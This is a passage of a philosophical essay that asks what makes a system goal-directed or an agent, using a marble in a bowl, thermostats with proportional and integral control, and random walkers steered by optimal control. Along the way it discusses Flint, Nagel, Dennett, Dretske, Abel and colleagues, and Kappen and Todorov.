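Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* similarly defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to evolve from a broad set of configurations towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. His examples include a ball in a valley and a computer program that finds √2 by starting from a guess and repeatedly stepping down the slope of (x² − 2)². The program follows the marble's equation in small discrete steps. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still converges to the same answer. Some first guesses don't lead to √2, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. With his step size, a first guess of −1 leads to −√2, and from 30 each step overshoots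 by more than the last.

Flint's definition excludes billiard balls bouncing around a table, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. It also excludes a satellite, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because although it keeps water in the bottle, a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

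Flint considers the ball in the valley a weak case, since a barrier across the slope would stop it. If a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom joined the system, it could lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system would cope with many more disturbances. Flint sees a continuous range of robustness between these two cases, but his scale has a zero, because he says the billiard table is not robust in any respect.

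The robot also makes the system easier to redirect. A tiny change to its memory could make it carry the ball to the top instead, but no change that small to a valley would do the same. Flint suggests that being easy to redirect may be a sign of something like an agent. This would be an odd criterion for living things, though. He notes that changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once, so a tree would score much lower than a simple robot.

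Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, also identifies goals with attractors, but only with "far-from-equilibrium" ones. He argues that this explains plasticity, persistence and the other features people use to define goal-directedness, without invoking vital forces or causes that work backwards in time. A system is far from equilibrium if a flow of energy keeps it going, as fuel keeps a flame alight. The marble at the bottom of its bowl needs no such flow to stay there, so it presumably has no goal in Heylighen's sense.

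The path cost shows that this restriction has some physical content. The noisy marble's most likely path up the bowl is its path down in reverse, so nobody could tell whether a film of its jostling was running forwards or backwards. In systems driven by a flow of energy, the most likely way out of an attractor is generally not the way in reversed.

But the restriction has the strange result that the vortex in a draining bath, an example Bedau mentions, would seem to have a goal while the marble has none. The vortex is far from equilibrium, lasts only as long as water keeps flowing into it, and re-forms if someone stirs it gently. Some philosophers may accept that such a system has a goal. Tugby, in *Teleology*, suggests that the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be goal-directed systems.

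### A rock in a well

Babcock and McShea's field theory is broader than Heylighen's account. Their main example is a dung beetle, which walks in a straight line away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal its ball of dung. The field that guides it is the pattern of polarized light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer get away from the pile. The light is available wherever the beetle goes, so the beetle can recover after something knocks it off course.

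Babcock and McShea apply the same scheme to a rock falling in a well. The gravitational field directs the rock towards the bottom, so they count the rock as goal-directed, but only minimally. McShea and Babcock's *Elusive but everywhere* contrasts such explanations with Aristotle's, in which a rock seeks the ground because of its own nature.

They cite the biologist Ernst Mayr in support because he used the word "teleomatic" for processes like this, in which simple physical laws produce an end state. But according to Okasha, Mayr introduced the category to exclude such automatic processes from the goal-directed ones, so he may not support their view.

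The theory has a more serious gap. The thrown ball moved in the same gravitational field as the rock but had no attractor. The rock ends up at the bottom of the well because the walls confine it and because it loses its energy when it lands. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that the field alone isn't enough to tell whether something will be goal-directed, and they say that one must also look at its internal mechanisms. But the missing factor in the rock's case is the ground, which absorbs the energy, rather than a mechanism inside the rock.

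Babcock and McShea hold that the rock is goal-directed but not an agent, because agency requires internal control. They illustrate this with two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out, however hard she swims against it. The other swims out to escape some noisy children. Both are goal-directed, but only the second acts as an agent in moving away from the shore, because what guides her is mainly internal. Babcock and McShea suppose that her wish for quiet is a large-scale pattern of brain activity that directs smaller motor centres within it, and that these direct her muscles.

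Babcock and McShea say that one thing controls another when changes in the first are reliably reflected in changes in the second. They define agency as control within a system, by a larger structure over a smaller one that it contains. A bacterium controls its flagellum, the rotating filament that propels it, whereas a rock controls no part of itself. The system need not be alive. They conclude that hurricanes have some agency because, once the eye has formed, a hurricane's large-scale rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

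This separates being pulled towards a state from directing oneself, and it gives a clear reason for saying that the marble is only pulled. But the definition of control is very weak, and the marble seems to meet it, because its core reliably moves when its outside does. To deny that the marble controls itself, one must say that its layers don't form a significant hierarchy, and it isn't obvious how much hierarchy is significant. This may be why Babcock and McShea say in one place that the falling rock is not agential and in another that it is negligibly agential.

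They also accept the surprising consequence that a beetle that can't see the sky has more agency than one that can and walks straight, because no external field constrains its direction. They regard this as a virtue of the theory, since organisms often do best by giving up some control to their surroundings. But the beetle that sees the sky moves its own legs just as much as the other does, and it responds to the light through its own eyes and brain. One can accept that agency requires internal control without accepting that a beetle has less agency when it steers by the sky.

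### Nagel's attempt to exclude the marble

Nagel didn't want to count the marble as goal-directed. If every return to equilibrium were goal-directed, he thought, the concept would apply to nearly all processes and would be superfluous. Flint's billiard table and satellite suggest that this is an exaggeration. But many people also feel that the marble and the kidneys belong in different categories, and Nagel added a third requirement to separate them.

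According to Patrick Suppes's *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980), the requirement is that the variables controlling the process be independent over their normal range, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The marble seems to fail this requirement, because its distance from the bottom, together with the shape of the bowl and the law of gravity, determines the force pushing it back. Suppes found the requirement reasonable, while Okasha calls it somewhat obscure.

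It is certainly unclear which variables Nagel had in mind. Bedau tries several readings and finds a counterexample to each:

| What the condition requires | The trouble with it |
| --- | --- |
| Any two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature passes |
| Two independent forces restore the goal state | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
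| The two restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the blood |
| The restoring force is independent of the disturbance | Working goal-directed systems fail, because they match one to the other |
| The same, except for links that the system's own structure creates | The marble passes |

Nagel himself proposed the version in the last row and illustrated it with the Watt governor, which steadies the speed of a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine, and as it speeds up they swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. So the link between speed and spread depends on how the machine is built, not on a law of nature.

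Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. If someone shatters the bowl, the marble's distance from its old resting place no longer determines a force pushing it back. A suitably shaped bowl can combine any distance with any force, which answers an objection Nagel's defender might raise, that the force isn't free to take any value because on a flat table it is always zero. The link between the marble's distance and the force, too, depends on structure as well as on laws, so like Bedau, I think Nagel's condition fails to exclude the marble.

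Requiring a more complicated or indirect connection doesn't help either. Bedau imagines hanging one modified pendulum from another, powering an electromagnet beneath them from a distant waterfall, and letting the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge set the temperature. The resulting system is very complicated but no more goal-directed than a simple pendulum.

Bedau proposes that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance contains a marble-like object in a bowl-like structure. The physics is unchanged, but the object's movements now help the creature stay upright, and Bedau concludes that they are part of a goal-directed system. His proposal explains why people readily call the kidneys goal-directed but hesitate to say the same of the marble. However, he claims only that the object becomes part of such a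 system, so the goal could still belong to the creature and not to the object.

Benefit is also a poor guide to a system's goal. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light indicate that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, but the benefit probably comes from something that accompanies this, such as avoiding predators. Identifying the goal requires disturbing the plankton and seeing what they restore, which was Nagel's original test.

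Okasha worries more generally that Nagel and Mayr both assumed they already knew which cases were goal-directed, and tested their definitions against those judgements. Bedau does the same with his pendulums. Someone who agrees with Flint that the ball in the valley is a weak but genuine case of goal-directedness will not see the pendulums as counterexamples.

The marble and the governor still differ physically in a way that Nagel's condition may have been meant to capture. The spread of the governor's arms changes with the engine's speed, and the correction works through that change. If someone clamps the arms, the engine still runs, but its speed drifts when the load changes. The bowl has no equivalent part to clamp, because nothing in it changes with the marble's distance from the bottom.

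## A thermostat: correcting an error

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by controlling a heater. Its sensor is traditionally a strip of two metals that bends as it cools. A dial fixes the set point, say 20 °C. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with the set point, and the difference is the error. If the room is too cold, the thermostat turns on the heater, which warms the air and straightens the strip until the heater goes off. This is feedback control, and the feedback is negative because the heater reduces the error that turned it on.

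### What the loop has that the bowl lacks

Like the arms of the Watt governor, the thermostat's sensor carries a signal that is separate from the thing it measures. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heater stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. A marble on a slope has no separate signal to distort, because the slope pushes it directly.

The loop also needs energy from outside, whereas the marble only has to lose energy. Without fuel, a heated room would drift to the outdoor temperature. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early account of such loops, describes energy as irrelevant and information as what goes round the circuit. Energy is indeed irrelevant to the signal, since a slight bend in a metal strip can release kilowatts of heat, but the correction stops when the fuel runs out.

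Finally, turning a thermostat's dial to 15 °C changes the set point but leaves the sensor, the heater and the room as they were. Moving a marble's resting place requires reshaping or tilting the bowl, which changes the forces on the marble. A definition quoted in *Conscious experience and emotion* describes a set point as an information input that may come from an external signal or from the structure of the system itself. If a thermostat has no dial, its set point is part of its structure and is harder to distinguish from the shape of a bowl.

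### What a stored error buys

Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors, and that the room loses 1 degree per unit of time for every degree by which it is warmer than the outside air. The heater's output, measured in degrees per unit of time, is 9 times the error. (Most household thermostats only switch a heater on and off, but a proportional one is easier to analyse.) With T for the room's temperature,

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=-T+9(20-T)=-10(T-18)$$

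The room settles at 18 °C, 2 degrees below the 20 °C target. With that error, the heater supplies 18 units of heat, which is exactly what the room loses. At 20 °C the error would be zero, so the heater would supply no heat and the room would cool. Raising the gain from 9 to 99 would bring the room to 19.8 °C, but no finite gain would bring it to 20 °C.

The same equation describes the marble in syrup if the bowl's lowest point is at 18. A graph of the temperature alone doesn't show whether a control loop or a simple physical equilibrium produced it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out more generally that systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly inside. Finding the loop requires interfering with its parts, for example with a candle.

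Now add a quantity z that accumulates the error over time, and let it contribute to the heating:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=20-T,\qquad \text{heat}=9(20-T)+9z$$

Engineers call this integral control. The system can settle only at 20 °C, because z keeps changing while any error remains. At that temperature, 9z supplies the 20 units of heat that the room loses. If someone adds the new term when the room is at 18 °C, with z starting from zero, the shortfall drops from 2 degrees to 0.8 after one unit of time and to 0.1 after three.

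The advantage is larger when conditions change. The table gives the temperature the room settles at, including for a heater jammed at 20 units.

| Heating | Outdoors 0 °C | Outdoors −10 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jammed at 20 units | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Proportional to the error | 18 °C | 17 °C |
| Proportional plus accumulated error | 20 °C | 20 °C |

In the bottom row, the room is at 20 °C in both kinds of weather, so the sensor's reading and the error are the same, but the heater supplies 20 units in one case and 30 in the other. The heater's output differs because z grew during the cold spell and now reflects the outdoor temperature, even though the thermostat has no outdoor sensor. So z is a modest form of memory. Many ordinary thermostats have a cruder memory. If the heater comes on at 19 °C and goes off at 21 °C, then at 20 °C it may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached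 last.

Memory can also make errors worse. *The Road to Wanting*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a thermostat whose thermometer sticks at 67 °F. The thermostat keeps running the heater and doesn't respond when the reading fails to rise, because it doesn't predict what its heating will do or learn from what happens. In the worked example, suppose the sensor sticks at one degree below the room's settled temperature. With proportional control, the room warms from 18 °C to 27 °C and stays there. With the accumulated term, it warms from 20 °C by 9 degrees per unit of time until the heater reaches its limit. Even after the sensor is repaired, z would keep the heating too high for a while.

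### Purpose as negative feedback

The idea that such loops explain purpose became prominent through *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth with Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

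The essay classifies behaviour by how an object and its surroundings affect each other, ignoring what is inside the object. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. Rosenblueth and his co-authors rejected the idea that all machines are purposeful. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo, however, has its purpose built into how it works.

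They then reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A snake's strike doesn't qualify, because it is too fast for the prey's movements to redirect it. This definition removes one old objection to teleology, that it seemed to require a cause later than its effect. The torpedo turns because of its present error, not because of a hit that may come later.

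Their most interesting evidence came from some patients with damage to the cerebellum. These patients show no obvious disorder at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their lips, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that overshoots its target and then overcorrects does the same. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback involved in such movements. The analogy doesn't establish this, but the theory was attractive because it explains a distinctive way of missing a goal as well as how one is reached. The room can overshoot too. Multiplying z by more than 25 instead of 9 makes the temperature swing around 20 °C before settling, and a slow enough sensor could make the swings grow.

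The essay never mentions thermostats, and its categories fit them awkwardly. It counts behaviour as passive if the object only controls energy that remains outside it, as a soaring bird does. By that rule, a thermostat on the wall is passive because the energy stays in the boiler, but a system made up of the thermostat and a boiler with its own oil tank is active. Whether there is any purposeful behaviour therefore depends on what one counts as part of the object.

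The claim that purposeful behaviour needs "signals from the goal" also has a problem when the goal doesn't exist. A torpedo can receive signals from a ship, but a thermostat can't receive any from a temperature of 20 °C that the room hasn't reached. People also look for treasure that was never buried. It is better to treat the thermostat's set point as the goal, since it exists whether or not the room reaches that temperature.

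The American engineer William T. Powers developed this version in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He argued that a control system controls what it senses, and varies its actions as much as it needs to. The candle illustrates this, because the thermostat keeps its sensor at the right temperature while the room is at the wrong one. In Powers's theory, an organism's set points are internal signals, and higher loops adjust the set points of lower ones. For example, a driver who wants to stay on the road keeps changing the angle she wants the steering wheel to be at.

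Some writers extend the scheme to everything an organism does. *Permutation Entropy as a Universal Disorder Criterion* compares people to central heating and counts partners, jobs and social positions among their set points. But steadiness alone is poor evidence of a set point. Water running into a bath with the plug out may settle at the level where it drains as fast as it arrives, though no part of the bath represents that level. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes the thermostat analogy even for blood calcium and glucose, both standard textbook examples. *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* calls the body's "homeostats" metaphorical constructs, and notes that systems biology treats a steady internal state as more of an outcome than a goal. A thermostat may therefore be a clearer case of error correction than some of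 the organs people compare to it.

### Treating the thermostat as an agent

Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a thing as a rational agent. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict a thing's behaviour from its material and the laws of nature, and the design stance, in which we assume that it will work as designed. Taking the intentional stance towards a thermostat means saying that it believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer and therefore turns on the heater.

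Dennett thought a thermostat was about the simplest artefact to which the intentional stance applies. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, treats it as a borderline case because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" is a worse description than Newton's laws, because it leaves the shape of the path unexplained. By contrast, the neural network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its numerical weights. This network is entirely reactive, so the intentional stance can apply to reactive systems.

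One might object that a description in terms of wants should tell us more than a mechanical one does. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* points out that an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers all these cases and no others, so "it wants food" identifies something they have in common that chemistry misses. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because one mechanism explains every closing of its switch.

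In *True Believers*, Dennett conceded that a thermostat's "beliefs" amount to very little. The same control mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it makes its states about temperature in particular. He thought that giving the device more ways of sensing and heating the room would make it harder to reattach to something else without reorganising it, and that beliefs appear gradually as these connections are added.

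Levin is less hesitant in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), where he replies to people who find it absurd that thermostats have goals. He argues that true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from primitive versions, and that simple homeostatic circuits are an ideal candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. Such a circuit combines mechanisms that measure a state, store a set point and reduce the difference between the two. None of these mechanisms could regulate the state alone. Someone who knows how to rewrite the set point can redirect the system without knowing how it will reach the new one. Levin also adopts a version of the intentional stance, in which researchers test which kind of model gives the best prediction and control. He warns that this can go too far, and that it isn't helpful to attribute hopes and dreams to thermostats.

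His evolutionary argument is weaker than the comparison with hydrogen. Complex goals surely had precursors, but a precursor of a goal need not be a goal, just as the feathers of flightless dinosaurs were not organs of flight. The better case for thermostats rests on what they do. They are goal-directed in the same sense as the marble, but they reach their final state by measuring an error, and changing a separate part changes which state they reach. Whether they are agents depends on whether these two features are enough for agency.

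*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats correcting an error as enough for the lowest degree of what it calls functional agency, which is autonomy in choosing the means to a given goal but not the goal itself. The thermostat has the simplest form of this agency because it responds only to the present temperature. A thermostat that responds to accumulated error would presumably rank slightly higher.

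### Those who refuse

Several recent accounts deny that a thermostat is an agent because it lacks alternatives. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, it "merely reacts", with no internal dynamics for evaluating other possible actions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes it as a delegated system rather than a delegated agent, because it uses its set point only for comparison with the temperature. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) defends a notion of agency that requires deliberation with a model, but accepts that other fields may need other concepts. Adding integral control wouldn't satisfy any of these accounts, because it gives the thermostat internal dynamics but doesn't make it compare possible actions.

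Fred Dretske raises a different objection. Okasha drew his minimal concept of agency, on which a thermostat does things, from Dretske's captive rat, but Dretske asked for more in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999). Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007) quotes Dretske's requirement for purposeful action: "The thinking must explain the doing." Dretske's example is a plant that changes colour. Botanists say it does this to attract pollinators, but Dretske answers that it would change colour whether or not any came.

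Unlike the plant, the thermostat does respond to success, since the heater goes off once the room is warm. Dretske's general theory gives a better reason for excluding the thermostat. The bend of the metal strip indicates the temperature and closes the switch. But the bend would close the switch even if it indicated nothing, just as a soprano's high note can shatter a glass whatever the words mean. What the bend indicates helps explain only why the strip is connected to a heater, and only because the engineer who connected it knew what the bend indicated. In a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on, seeing the light leads to pressing because, in the rat's own past, the light indicated that pressing would bring food. What the rat's internal state indicates therefore helps explain what the rat does.

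This test draws a real distinction between systems that acquire their connections through their own successes and those that don't, but it doesn't separate animals from machines. The engineer also set the link between z and the heater, so integral control fails, but a thermostat that adjusted its own gain after measuring how quickly the room warms would at least partly pass. Inborn behaviour would fail, so if the wiping movements of James's headless frog were entirely inherited, then on this view the frog wasn't acting, even when it switched to the other foot. Excluding such behaviour is a serious drawback when looking for the least an agent must have.

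### Borrowed goals

The most common reason for refusing to call a thermostat an agent is that its goal isn't its own. The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson contrasts machines, whose purposes come from outside, with organisms, whose purposes come from their own organisation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies this contrast to learning programs whose goal is set by an engineer through a reward function, a rule that scores what they do. It describes their standards of success as "borrowed, not generated".

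*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, offers a test that supports a similar verdict. On their account, an agent would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. If someone modified the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt. In the worked example with proportional control, reversing the heater's effect changes the equation to dT/dt = 8(T − 22.5). A room at 18 °C then gets colder at an increasing rate, because each drop in temperature makes the thermostat run the modified heater harder. But designers who had known about the change would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

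The test is clear and practical, but the result depends on which change one tries. An engineer could add a circuit that reverses the thermostat's response whenever heating makes the error grow. That thermostat would adapt to the modified heater but still fail if someone moved its sensor to another room. Humans pass more of these tests than thermostats do, but not all of them, which suggests that the difference is one of degree.

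The origin of a goal also seems less important than it first appears. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge got his goal from someone else, and he still acts when he defends it. One might answer that the soldier, unlike the thermostat, could disobey. But then the relevant difference is that the thermostat can't question or replace its set point, which would be true even if lightning had assembled it by chance.

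Evolution cannot simply take the engineer's place either. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* argues that tracing an organism's goals to evolution only moves the problem back a step, because evolution presupposes things that survive and reproduce. Those who say that an organism's goals are its own must therefore explain how it generates them, and most look for the explanation in the work the organism does to keep itself alive. A thermostat does no such work, and it is not harmed if the room freezes.

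### Does it depend on the frame?

So far the verdict on the thermostat has changed with the boundary, the test and the meaning of "goal". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They work mostly at Google DeepMind, and they start from four conditions that they draw largely from Barandiaran and colleagues:

- Boundary: something separates the system from its surroundings.
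- Source of action: the system produces its own actions.
- Goal: the system has goals or norms that regulate its dealings with its environment.
- Adaptivity: the system selects its outputs in the light of its inputs, so as to pursue the goal.

On this definition, a system must have all four properties to be an agent. Abel and colleagues claim that checking for each property requires an arbitrary prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

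Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. One could likewise draw the thermostat's boundary around its casing or include the heater. In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, moving the boundary between a program and its environment can change which behaviour counts as optimal. Abel and colleagues acknowledge the natural reply that a different boundary picks out a different system, and they say their case doesn't depend on this condition alone.

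They argue that whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causal variables one considers. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. They cite Kenton and colleagues, who say that their method finds agents only relative to a choice of variables. The thermostat is an imperfect example of this dependence, because including its designers also changes which system one is judging.

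The most important argument is that every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving that output. The same problem arises in the mathematics of inferring goals from behaviour, because a reward function that assigns zero to everything makes all behaviour equally good and so is consistent with whatever a system does. Ruling out such empty goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of usefulness, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as part of the frame.

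Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. A thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but not in the sense of changing the rule that determines that output.

Abel and colleagues infer that agency depends on the frame because it is the conjunction of these four frame-dependent conditions. This doesn't follow by logic alone, because a conjunction of frame-dependent properties can have the same truth value in every frame. For example, whether a tree is to the left or right of a house depends on where one stands, but it is never both. The argument also needs at least one acceptable frame in which a system meets all four conditions and another in which it doesn't. That is plausible for the thermostat but much less so for a person planning a journey. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a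 proof.

Even if they are right, agency wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both speeds are objective. But physics has a rule for converting one speed into the other, and it identifies quantities that are the same in both frames. There is no such rule for agency yet, and until there is a principled way of choosing frames, observers with different interests may reasonably choose different ones.

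Some facts about thermostats don't depend on that choice. Abel and colleagues mention that behaviour fails to determine a system's goal "without intervention", and the table above describes an intervention. When it is 0 °C outdoors, the jammed heater and the integral controller both give a room at 20 °C, and one could say that either has the goal of keeping it there. When the outdoor temperature drops by 10 degrees, the room with the jammed heater cools by 10 degrees, while the room with the integral controller returns to 20 °C. These temperatures are the same whether we call both systems agents or neither.

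The dispute about adaptivity is similar. "Adaptive" can mean that a system's output changes or that its rule changes, and once someone specifies which they mean, whether the thermostat is adaptive has a definite answer. The frame determines how much correction, against which disturbances, a system must achieve before it counts as pursuing a goal. One observer might accept the proportional controller, which lets the room cool by 1 degree when the temperature outside drops by 10 degrees, while another might insist on integral control.

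## A random walker on target: telling steering from chance

A jammed heater and a working thermostat can both leave a room at 20 °C, and we can tell them apart only when the weather changes. The problem is harder with things that move at random, because chance and selection together can make an entire recorded path look goal-directed.

A crowd of walkers takes tiny random steps along a line, with each step equally likely to go left or right. They move like the marble in syrup, but on level ground. In suitable units, a walker's displacement after t seconds follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance t. Someone films each walker until time T, then deletes the films of those that didn't finish at a chosen point b. The walkers in the remaining films appear to head for b, although all their steps were random.

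### Walkers kept and walkers steered

Suppose one of the survivors is at x at time t. Divide the remaining time into many equal steps. The steps must add up to b − x, or the walker would not have survived the selection. Unsteered steps are all alike, and the selection depends only on their sum, so on average each step covers an equal share of the distance. The survivors therefore appear to drift at

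$$\frac{b-x}{T-t}$$

With x = 0, b = 4 and 2 seconds left, the drift is 2 units per second. A survivor that has overshot to x = 5 with half a second left drifts back at 2 units per second, so survivors appear to correct their mistakes. An unsteered walker gets from 0 to within 0.1 of 4 in 2 seconds about once in a thousand attempts, but the viewer never sees the failures.

Now give some walkers engines. An engine adds a velocity u to the random motion and uses effort at the rate u²/2, so doubling the speed quadruples the rate. The walker must reach b at time T with the least effort on average. Let V(x, t) be the smallest average cost still to come for a walker at x at time t. Over a short time, the walker pays for its effort, moves by u times that duration on average, and spreads out because of the noise. V therefore obeys

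$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}=\min_u\left[\frac{u^2}{2}+u\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}+\frac12\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial x^2}\right]$$

The bracket is smallest when u = −∂V/∂x, which means that the walker should steer down the slope of V.

There is one complication. Hitting b exactly would take infinite effort on average, because noise just before the deadline would demand ever more violent corrections. So let a miss cost (b − x)²/2s instead, where s is a small tolerance. The solution is then

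$$V=\frac{(b-x)^2}{2(T-t+s)}+\frac12\ln\frac{T-t+s}{s},\qquad u=\frac{b-x}{T-t+s}$$

As s shrinks towards zero, u approaches (b − x)/(T − t), which is the survivors' drift. The two groups also have the same noise, so their recorded paths have the same statistics, and nobody can tell from the films alone which group had engines.

The costs match as well. For the journey from 0 to 4 in 2 seconds with s = 0.01, V is about 6.6, of which 4.0 comes from covering the distance and the rest from dealing with noise. If the selector applies the same tolerance to unsteered walkers, keeping each one with probability e^(−miss²/2s), about 1 in 760 survives, and the natural logarithm of 760 is about 6.6. In general, the least cost of steering to a target is minus the logarithm of an unsteered walker's chance of surviving the selection.

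The match holds only for walkers that steer efficiently. Even without noise, a walker that stands still for the first second and then covers the distance at 4 units per second uses 8 units of effort instead of the 4 needed at a steady pace. Its film would stand out because selecting unsteered walkers by where they finish doesn't produce long waits followed by sprints. Films can therefore reveal inefficient steering, but they can't distinguish the most efficient steering from chance.

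### Moving the target

To tell the groups apart, we can move b to −4 while a walker is at x = 0 with 2 seconds left. A steered walker that receives the new value turns round and drifts at −2, while an unsteered walker continues without drift. The steered walker finishes within 0.3 of −4 more than 99% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for the unsteered one, so even one trial is strong evidence.

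However, the experimenter has to keep track of every walker. If she moves b and again deletes the films of those that miss, the remaining walkers will drift at −2 and appear to have turned. But they are different walkers from the ones she would have kept before, just as a different ray from the lamp reaches an observer after someone puts a block of glass in the way.

In statistical terms, selecting walkers by where they arrive is conditioning, which changes what we should believe about why they arrived there. Moving the target is an intervention, which cuts the target's position off from its usual causes. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) applies this distinction to a controller that is unsure which model of its situation is right. The controller updates its weighting of the models by Bayes' rule but treats its own past actions as interventions, so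 it doesn't count them as evidence about their usual causes.

### From least action to optimal control

The equation for V closely resembles one from mechanics. It belongs to optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system to minimize a chosen quantity. In the mechanical version, a free particle of mass 1 leaves a fixed point at a fixed time, and S(x, t) is the physical action of its path to x at time t. William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi showed in the nineteenth century that S obeys the first equation below. The second is the walker's equation without noise, which comes from the method Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s.

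$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial t}=-\frac12\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}=+\frac12\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\right)^2$$

The signs differ because S adds up the action along the path behind the particle, while V adds up the effort along the path ahead of the walker. Without noise, the walker's total effort equals the physical action of the free particle, and the path of least effort is the particle's own motion at constant velocity. This effort also equals the Onsager–Machlup action of the same path on level ground. Optimal control is more general than mechanics because it can minimize any quantity, such as fuel or risk, limit what the engine can do, and include noise, which adds the second-derivative term. It also requires V to be a true minimum, whereas S need only be stationary.

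The thrown ball needs no information about its landing place, because its present state, which includes its velocity, already determines where it will land. The walker's position doesn't determine where the walker will end up. Two walkers at x = 0 with 2 seconds left, one bound for 4 and the other for −4, need opposite pushes. Something other than position must therefore differ between them now, such as a stored target, an incoming signal or the way they are built.

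Steering depends on the future in the sense that the present push must reflect where the walker is to be and how long it has left. For a walker on an open line, the simple rule (b − x)/(T − t) is enough. It is a proportional thermostat with set point b and a gain that rises as the deadline approaches, from 0.5 with 2 seconds left to 5 with 0.2 seconds left. If there are walls or several possible targets, V usually has no such simple formula, and something has to work out what each push would lead to.

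In the 2000s, Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov showed that for a large class of problems this is easier than it looks. Write V = −ln h. Bellman's equation for the noisy walker contains the square of a slope, but in terms of h the square cancels, leaving

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial t}=-\frac12\frac{\partial^2h}{\partial x^2}$$

Here h is an unsteered walker's chance of surviving the selection. A walker can therefore find its best push by simulating many unsteered walks from where it stands, discarding the failures, and taking the average first step of the successful ones. Todorov's version covers choices among separate options and penalizes steering by how far it changes the probabilities of the next step. Both are forms of planning as inference. The walker itself now makes the selection that misled the viewer of the films, and does so before it moves.

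The method works only if the engine pushes in the same directions as the noise and the penalties for effort and failure are in the right proportion to the noise. A walker that weighs effort and failure differently still has a best way to steer, but keeping only the successful random walks won't reveal it.

### Causal entropic forces

A system can also steer without a particular destination. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a force that pushes a system towards states from which many futures are possible. The force is T<sub>c</sub>∇S<sub>c</sub>, where S<sub>c</sub> is the entropy, or spread, of the paths the system could take over a period τ, ∇ is the gradient with respect to its present state, and T<sub>c</sub> sets the strength.

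A row of five squares shows how this works. A particle must move one square left or right at each step and can't pass the walls at the ends. Counting the paths from each square gives:

| Starting square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paths of one step | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Paths of two steps | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

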